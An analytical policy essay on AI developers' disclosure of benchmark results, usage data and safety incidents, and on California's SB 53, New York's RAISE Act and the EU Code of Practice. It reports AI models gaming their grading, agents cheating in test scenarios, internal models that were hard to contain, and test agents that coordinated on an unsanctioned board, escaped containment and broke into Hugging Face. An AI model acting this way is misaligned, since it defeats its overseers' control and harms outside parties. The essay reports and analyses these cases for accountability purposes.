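| o3 on FrontierMath | About 10% (released model, Epoch's test) | 25% (prerelease model, OpenAI's test) |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 20% (eight tries) | 32% (with a tool for running Python code) |
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 | 76% (limited computation) | 88% (limits lifted) |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 63% (standard harness) | 99.9% (more powerful harness) |

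o3-mini scored only 11% in Epoch's own test, even though Epoch also lets models run Python. So "with Python" doesn't fully describe the test conditions either.

Both scores in each row are valid, but they are useful to different readers. Customers want to know how the model performs at the settings they can buy. People assessing danger should pay more attention to the higher score, since a determined attacker can also make many attempts and build better tools. A developer can help both groups by publishing both scores with the conditions under which each was measured.

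The developer also has to say which version it tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released version of o3 did significantly worse on ARC Prize's tests than the preview. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, Forlini writes.

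Prompts and code can matter as much to a test result as the model does. Epoch publishes its full FrontierMath prompt, which allows a model up to a million tokens per problem and forces it to answer after 660,000. Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it, so some earlier failures may have been due only to the lower limit. In the 2025 Index, only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat their capability tests.

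None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap without access to that data, so only the developer can easily supply the figure. Developers may be reluctant to report it because it can only make a good score look worse.

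### A checklist for dangerous knowledge

McCaslin and colleagues turned many of these points into a reporting standard called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Bommasani is one of its authors. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test relates to, and what result would cause concern
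- how many questions it has, and who or what marks the answers
- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance
- how much the results vary from run to run
- how well human experts do on the same questions
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

Some of these details could help somebody make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold them from the public if it showed them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and published a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise if the body has the staff and time to read the details.

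STREAM measures the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test. Other experts could at least see from the description that the test was bad.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and all came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, which leaves 23 to meet. At least one report partly met 16 of them, but only eight were fully met in any report. Individual tests did worse, and the best-documented test in Google's report met five of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even counting partial passes.

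No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission seems the most serious, because a developer that never says what would worry it can call any result acceptable.

One of the report's examples shows how an accurate number could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, using a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format was probably no longer able to distinguish the two models, so a reader who saw only the equal scores could wrongly conclude that o3 was no more dangerous. This was hardly deception, since OpenAI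 had stated the format and SecureBio did not publish its recommended method until after OpenAI's o3 report.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's chart, and the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts faced a harder format on one test. Even so, readers concerned that a model might help with biological weapons would learn something very different from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier models.

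All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before publishing.

### Late reports and changing numbers

Even a thorough report is less useful if it comes out after the model. TechCrunch reported two cases in spring 2025. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March but published its first safety report weeks later, and called the initial release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Either label may have been fair, but the developer that chose it was also deciding whether a report was due. Reed and colleagues found that some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little about chemical and biological tests to grade. In the 2025 Index, only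 AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests on time.

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing long system cards on release day, but the scores it reported sometimes changed after publication. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a blog post that it took down and republished later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath, the score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Astra's own score stayed at 97.6%, so for a while its lead looked much bigger.

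OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed in the last hours before a launch, but he wanted companies to report what had changed about a test whenever they revised a score. Epoch already keeps a log of such changes for FrontierMath.

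The system card should have made clear which hallucination rate was right. But two Stanford researchers, Mike Hardy and Anka Reuel, who had helped write the California report, told Forlini that it gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. That number is about the easiest item on STREAM's list to report, and without it nobody can judge whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% could be due to chance.

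### One test for every company

Readers can't easily compare developers' own reports, because each company chooses its tests. For example, Google wrote in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. It is hard to say whether a competitor's model behaved better or worse.

An outside tester can give every model the same tasks. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

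Google's statement was about a different model and setting, so these results don't contradict it. But they give readers a sense of scale that the word "rare" does not. The gap between the two Google models also shows that a company's reputation for safety is a poor guide to the safety of any particular model.

The working group's questions also apply to Gray Swan. Readers should know whether any of the companies it grades are its customers, and whether developers saw the scenarios in advance. A low rate on 25 scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate on others, especially if developers start training their models to do well on the tracker. Because the tracker covers models that have already been released, its results come too late to inform the decision to release them.

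### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, the public would know less about the models that most worried their developers than about the released ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

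Testing can also do harm before there is a product to report on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A rule that required disclosure only at release would not have covered the incident.

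In a chapter on lessons from other industries, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that oversight is critical for "internal testing and safety controls" as well as for what a company releases. They compared AI with biosecurity, where regulations cover research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it. But in their passage on disclosure, they asked about "pre-deployment" testing without saying whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. A developer could read this as a request for a system card at launch and no earlier disclosure.

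It would be better to make a first report due when staff outside the research team start using a model, and SB 53 already requires large developers to tell the state about some risks from internal use. Companies can fairly object that they train many versions of a model, and that a full system card for each would take a lot of work and show competitors what is coming. A short public notice would avoid most of both problems. The company could include the general description of the model's work that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and state that the model is much more capable than its public ones, which dangerous abilities the company has tested for, and whether the model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework. Test scores and methods could come later. Competitors would still learn that a stronger model exists, but Axios already reported that in November.

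## What should be published about how models are used?

Tests before release can only suggest how a model will affect people. After release, companies can track who uses it, where, and for what. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish these facts under the heading "downstream impact", partly to show where AI causes harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly publish statistics about their chatbots, which is an improvement. But it is still hard to find out what businesses do with AI, how people use open-weight models, and whether the people affected end up better or worse off.

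The working group noted that people could use a foundation model in almost any field, but actual use is much more concentrated. It cited Anthropic's early data on Claude, which showed that people used it mostly for software development and technical writing. Based on that data, a legislator worried about jobs would look first at programmers.

### Why developers said so little

The working group called this the worst area because developers averaged 15% on impact in the 2024 Index. No developer scored any points for affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geographic statistics.

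In that edition of the Index, Bommasani and colleagues attributed many of these gaps to developers not knowing how their models are used. A developer that sells access to a business may not learn what the business's customers do with the model unless the business monitors them and passes the information on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their own chatbots and have since published statistics from them.

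For 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced most of the questions about impact with ones that developers could answer more easily. These cover the main products that use the model, how many people use them each month, the split between consumers and businesses, the five largest business users, and the five largest government contracts. The answers are useful, but they describe users, and a model can also affect people who never use it. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the applicants appear in none of these figures. Only one of the seven impact indicators concerns the model's effects, and it covers only benefits.

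### Counting at the hosts

The working group's most distinctive idea was that hosts as well as developers should report usage, so that the figures would cover open-weight models. Adding up the hosts' counts would take some care.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model on a download site. Two cloud companies, North and South, run it for customers. A router, a service that forwards each request to a suitable host, sends some traffic to both. A hospital downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. The table gives invented figures for one month.

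| Organisation | What it reports | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | 50,000 downloads | The hospital downloaded the model once for 3,000 staff, while one software firm's servers downloaded it 2,000 times |
| North | 10 million queries from 30,000 accounts | One account belongs to a tutoring app with 200,000 pupils |
| South | 6 million queries from 20,000 accounts | 8,000 of these customers also have accounts with North |
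| Router | 4 million queries from 5,000 accounts | North and South have already counted all these queries |
| Hospital | Nothing | Its staff sent 2 million queries |

The reported queries add up to 20 million. The true total is 18 million, with 16 million at the two cloud companies and 2 million at the hospital. The error is fairly small only because omitting the hospital's queries partly offsets the double counting. The accounts add up to 55,000, but this total includes some customers twice and leaves out nearly all the pupils.

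Double-counting of queries is easy to fix. Only the company whose computers run the model should count a query, and routers should report their traffic separately. Double-counting of users is harder to fix, because North and South would have to compare customer lists to find the overlap, which would harm privacy and competition. Queries are therefore a better basis for totals, although a query may be anything from a short question to one of hundreds of steps in an agent's task. Reporting tokens as well would help show this difference. Someone would have to ask the hospital about its use.

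Some distributors already publish data that help compare the popularity of open models. Hugging Face shows each model's recent downloads, and OpenRouter, which routes requests to models, ranks them by the tokens they process. Neither figure shows how many people use a model.

Counts of downloads, queries and users also leave out what people use a model for, which was the working group's main interest. A host that has promised not to inspect its customers' prompts cannot classify them, but it could ask businesses for their industry when they open an account. The answers would be crude, since a bank might use a model for anything from fraud detection to staff newsletters, but they would give some idea of which sectors use open models.

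### Classifying conversations without reading them

A company that runs its own chatbot can learn more, because it has the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) traced the growth of ChatGPT's consumer version from its launch to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 700 million.

The researchers did not read any messages. According to Harvard, where one of them works, the process first removed personally identifiable information, and language models then sorted the messages into categories. The researchers also used a "data clean room", a secure system that ran only pre-approved queries and, according to United Nations University, returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

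*What ChatGPT Users Want*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of the messages, writing 28.1% and requests for information 21.3%. National Review noted that only 4.2% concerned computer programming. Writing was the most common use at work, and about two-thirds of all writing requests were to change text the user had supplied.

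So a legislator who had seen only the Claude data would have badly overestimated how much chatbot use is programming. But the ChatGPT study covered only adults logged in to consumer accounts. It left out business subscriptions, so it probably understates professional programming.

OpenAI now publishes this kind of research regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. It breaks down use by topic, age group and region, and separates work from personal use. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse the data if they give credit. But the world map ranks countries by messages per person without giving the number of messages, so readers cannot tell whether the country in tenth place uses ChatGPT nearly as much as the leader or half as much.

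Anthropic's equivalent is its Economic Index. Earlier editions each used a sample from a single week. For the latest edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled some conversations every day, which let it track how usage changed from hour to hour. It also added a classifier that sorts each conversation by its main output, such as an explanation, a document or code.

In Claude's chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The tax result is a useful check on the method because the deadline was already known. If the classifier had missed the spike, there would be little reason to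 trust it on subjects where the right answer is unknown.

Comparing the two companies' figures is risky. Guidance accounts for 28% of ChatGPT use and 11% of Claude use, but the companies may define guidance differently. The units also differ, because the ChatGPT study counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. Counting messages would give the first about 13 times as much weight as the second, even though each produces one article. Legislators who want comparable reports will need to specify the unit and a common set of categories.

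### What usage logs miss

Business use is the largest gap. OpenAI warns that its data on individual users excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, and so probably under-represents business and technical uses. It publishes separate data on organisations, called Enterprise Signals. Anthropic includes traffic from businesses that connect their software directly to its servers, but not from those that reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Collecting figures from hosts, as the working group suggested, would therefore help with closed models too.

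A company that can see a conversation may still not know who the user is. Anthropic matches tasks to the occupations that usually perform them, but acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs. It also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 responses to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other kinds of work. A reader who treated the task figures as a count of workers would greatly underestimate how many managers use Claude.

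Results are even harder to observe. For its January edition, Anthropic (2026) measured success by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts, so Claude was judging its own work, often before anyone could know how things turned out. For example, a transcript may show that Claude wrote an email to a landlord, but not whether the landlord fixed the boiler.

Surveys and interviews can fill some of these gaps. In the Economic Index survey, 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. These answers are expectations, and the sample is unusual. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

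Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring. Usage logs would not reveal this important finding, because they don't record jobs that companies never advertise. But companies may be reluctant to discuss layoffs with a supplier, and 58 Anthropic customers don't represent the whole economy.

A handful of AI labs hold most data on real use, and their reports often answer the labs' own questions, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Public collections of conversations are open to everyone, but they lean towards casual use. Anthropic therefore ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. The company collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results independently. This is a good model, especially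 for questions a company might prefer not to ask, such as whether heavy users become more isolated. It would be even better if the company could not veto a study because it disliked the question.

### Monitoring by public bodies

The working group also mentioned a different approach, in which government agencies monitor the market themselves. It said the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had begun to explore this.

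The CMA started a review of foundation models in 2023, and its April 2024 update identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six large technology companies. These findings help show whether a few companies control the market, but are much less useful for learning what people use the models for. Usage also matters to the CMA's decisions. In October 2025, it brought Google's general search service under a stricter set of competition rules. It included the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant, and said it would keep that choice under review. To review it properly, the CMA would need to know how many people use Gemini in place of a search engine.

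Unlike a developer, a public body can combine figures from competitors that would never share them with each other, and it has no product to promote. A statistics agency could also survey organisations like the hospital in the example, which no host can see. But a competition authority will collect what it needs for competition cases, so a government that also wants to know about jobs, education or health has to give some agency that task and the staff to do it.

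### Privacy and commercial secrets

The working group thought most of the disclosures it wanted posed no privacy problem, but it made an exception for "detailed usage data", which can include what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' plans.

Publishing totals avoids most of the risk to privacy. Almost nobody could identify a user from the fact that 17% of conversations produce explanations. The risk grows when a company combines categories, since a figure for one occupation in one small town at 5 a.m. might describe a single person. Minimum group sizes reduce this risk, and Anthropic merged occupations with few survey respondents for the same reason. Users may still object to a company's software analysing their private conversations at all. The company should tell them about the analysis and let them opt out of research, even though this would make the sample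 a little less representative.

If usage statistics leave out groups smaller than 100, they would not show 40 people using a model to plan frauds. Such statistics are therefore a poor way to find rare but serious harms, which is one reason the working group separately recommended a system for reporting incidents.

Companies can also object that usage data reveals sensitive business information. A breakdown by industry would show competitors which customers to pursue. If a host has one very large customer, publishing the host's total usage would disclose that customer's activity. Naming the largest business users, as the 2025 Index suggests, might break a promise of confidentiality.

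These are fair objections to publishing exact, immediate figures for each company, but they are much weaker against ranges, delayed figures, or industry-wide totals. Hosts could give exact numbers to a statistics agency, which could publish a combined figure and withhold any total that one company dominates. Government contracts deserve less protection than private ones because taxpayers pay for them. OpenAI already publishes commercially valuable usage data when it announces how many people use ChatGPT each week, so it would be hard for the company to argue that a rough breakdown by industry is unsafe to disclose.

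## Which of these disclosures has the law required since?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about three of the five areas: safety practices, the security of unreleased weights, and testing before release. It requires nothing about training data and almost nothing about how people use a model after release. In the three areas, developers only have to discuss catastrophic risks, and they can largely decide how much detail to give.

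The law draws explicitly on the report. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credit the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". It quotes the report to justify the bill's scope, its rules on safety disclosure and its system for reporting incidents.

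### Who has to disclose, and about which risks

A "frontier developer" under SB 53 is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

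The law relies on computing power, although the working group doubted that outsiders could verify the figure. However, it requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell that the law covers it, and whether anyone else can check. These criteria closely follow a passage of the report that the committee quotes. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature would have to make.

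A risk is "catastrophic" if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside this definition. Most of the scams, biased outputs and privacy violations for which there was already clear evidence in 2025 would also fall outside it.

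The law therefore focuses on risks for which the evidence was still incomplete. That fits the working group's argument that disclosure should produce evidence, but the report's passage on safety practices was not limited to catastrophes.

### What SB 53 requires in each area

| Area | What SB 53 requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Nothing | Nobody |
| Safety practices | A framework describing how a large developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The public; summaries about internal use go to the state |
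| Security practices | A description, in the framework, of how the developer protects unreleased weights | The public |
| Pre-deployment testing | Summaries of assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part | The public, by the time of release |
| Downstream impact | Intended uses and restrictions, but not actual use; reports of the most serious incidents | The public for uses; the state for incidents |

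A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for its safety practices. In the framework, the developer must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes when a model crosses them, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

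The duty to follow the framework is the strongest part of the law because it makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company chooses what to promise. The committee says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", even though the law's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The committee quotes the report's sentence on safety cases, but the law does not require them. OpenAI could still promise in its framework to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk without saying how much is sufficient.

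The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The working group wanted both groups covered. The developer does not have to say which class of attacker it could stop, or whether anyone independent has checked its protections.

On testing, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A system card can serve as the report. OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but SB 53 defines frontier models by computing power. A company might still call a release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That exemption would be hard to apply to a product open to everyone.

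SB 53 requires a large developer to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can say so. The law does not ask for the other details the working group wanted, such as what access evaluators had and who paid them. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further bills on outside evaluation. According to CIO Dive, a technology news site, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can check AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These bills may make good evaluators easier to find, but SB 53 still does not require a developer to hire one.

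SB 53 does not cover where training data comes from, which California addresses separately in AB 2013. On downstream impact, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but these don't show how people actually use the model. The working group also proposed that companies hosting open-weight models report downloads and queries, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

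### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made information about these assessments public, but the final law exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff who need them. The public will therefore learn least about models used only inside the company, including those that reportedly worry developers' own staff most.

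All frontier developers, large or not, must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

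When a developer publishes a document, it may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to send the full version to the state, so an official who suspects an unjustified redaction has to ask for it.

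The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also can't make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. In both cases, statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the law protects them from retaliation. These employees may be the best check on false statements, since outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a company. Legislators removed protection for contractors from the bill before it passed.

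A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face a fine under that clause.

### The first year

Some companies responded to the law by writing a second framework. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. OpenAI published its second framework the following May. Having two documents makes sense because a legal document needs precise wording and a research policy may need to change quickly. But it also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the document it is not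 legally bound to follow. The ban on false statements should still apply to both documents.

It is harder to say whether every company covered by the law has complied, because SB 53 has no public register of large developers. If a company has no framework, an outsider has to work out whether it needed one, and that depends on figures on computing power that companies seldom publish.

Publishing a framework has not stopped companies from lowering their standards. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found in a 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows this. A company that removes a promise from its framework must publish and explain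 the change, but the explanation does not need anyone's approval.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken the law came within six weeks. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

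OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a High cyber rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model.

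Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The last point seems right, because a rule does little to limit a release if the developer can wait until that day to explain what the rule means.

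OpenAI's good faith might not be a defense either. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on false statements. The penalty clause lists failing to follow a framework as a separate violation, without that exception. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

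The most serious known incident of the year probably fell outside the reporting rules. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

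KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which slightly overstates the exclusion. It appears only in the fourth definition and covers only evaluations designed to provoke that kind of deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so if its agents had deceived the company to escape, it might have had to report the deception. Still, the law should not leave a company to work this out after its software has attacked another business.

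The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED noted that by then OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other companies may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them.

In August OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company now wanted requirements that go beyond disclosure. Developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing, and follow stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

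#### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. One possible reason is that these laws apply whether or not anyone was injured. They also allow the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

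Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and ignored signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026) reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* on the day Bonta announced it, and was still waiting for OpenAI's comment.

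These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet. But they show how little the state could learn from SB 53 alone. If the law had required developers to report every escape from a test environment, Bonta's office might have had a basic list of incidents before it issued a subpoena.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's text of the act also repeats one of California's findings almost word for word.

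Like California's law, New York's will require large developers to publish a framework and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Its definition of an incident is similarly narrow and includes theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. A shorter deadline would not have helped much with the attack on Hugging Face. Incident reports are also exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

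New York's main addition is a regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, they must also file disclosure statements, renew them every two years and pay fees to fund the office. Registration should at least settle which companies the law covers. The department can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could ask for a missing disclosure without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

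Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit on 17 November to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI rules.

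If every state keeps its reports confidential, a regulator in one state may not know what a company has told regulators in another. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. The public would still not see the reports.

### The EU's Code of Practice

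The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and asked the state not to duplicate them.

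The Code is similar but requires considerably more. Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. The developer must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or it cannot find qualified evaluators. Finally, it must state which kinds of attackers, including insiders, its security protections are meant to stop.

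The Code also covers subjects that SB 53 leaves out. Developers must document where their training data came from and how much computation and energy they used, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also report serious incidents, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

Much of this information never reaches the public. Developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and risk reports only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. European regulators can therefore learn much more than Californian ones, but the public may learn more from the documents that California requires.

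| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the AI Act |
| Deadline for serious incidents | Usually 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable in itself |
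| Explanation of why the risk is acceptable | Not required | Not required | Goes to the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

### Could federal law replace these rules?

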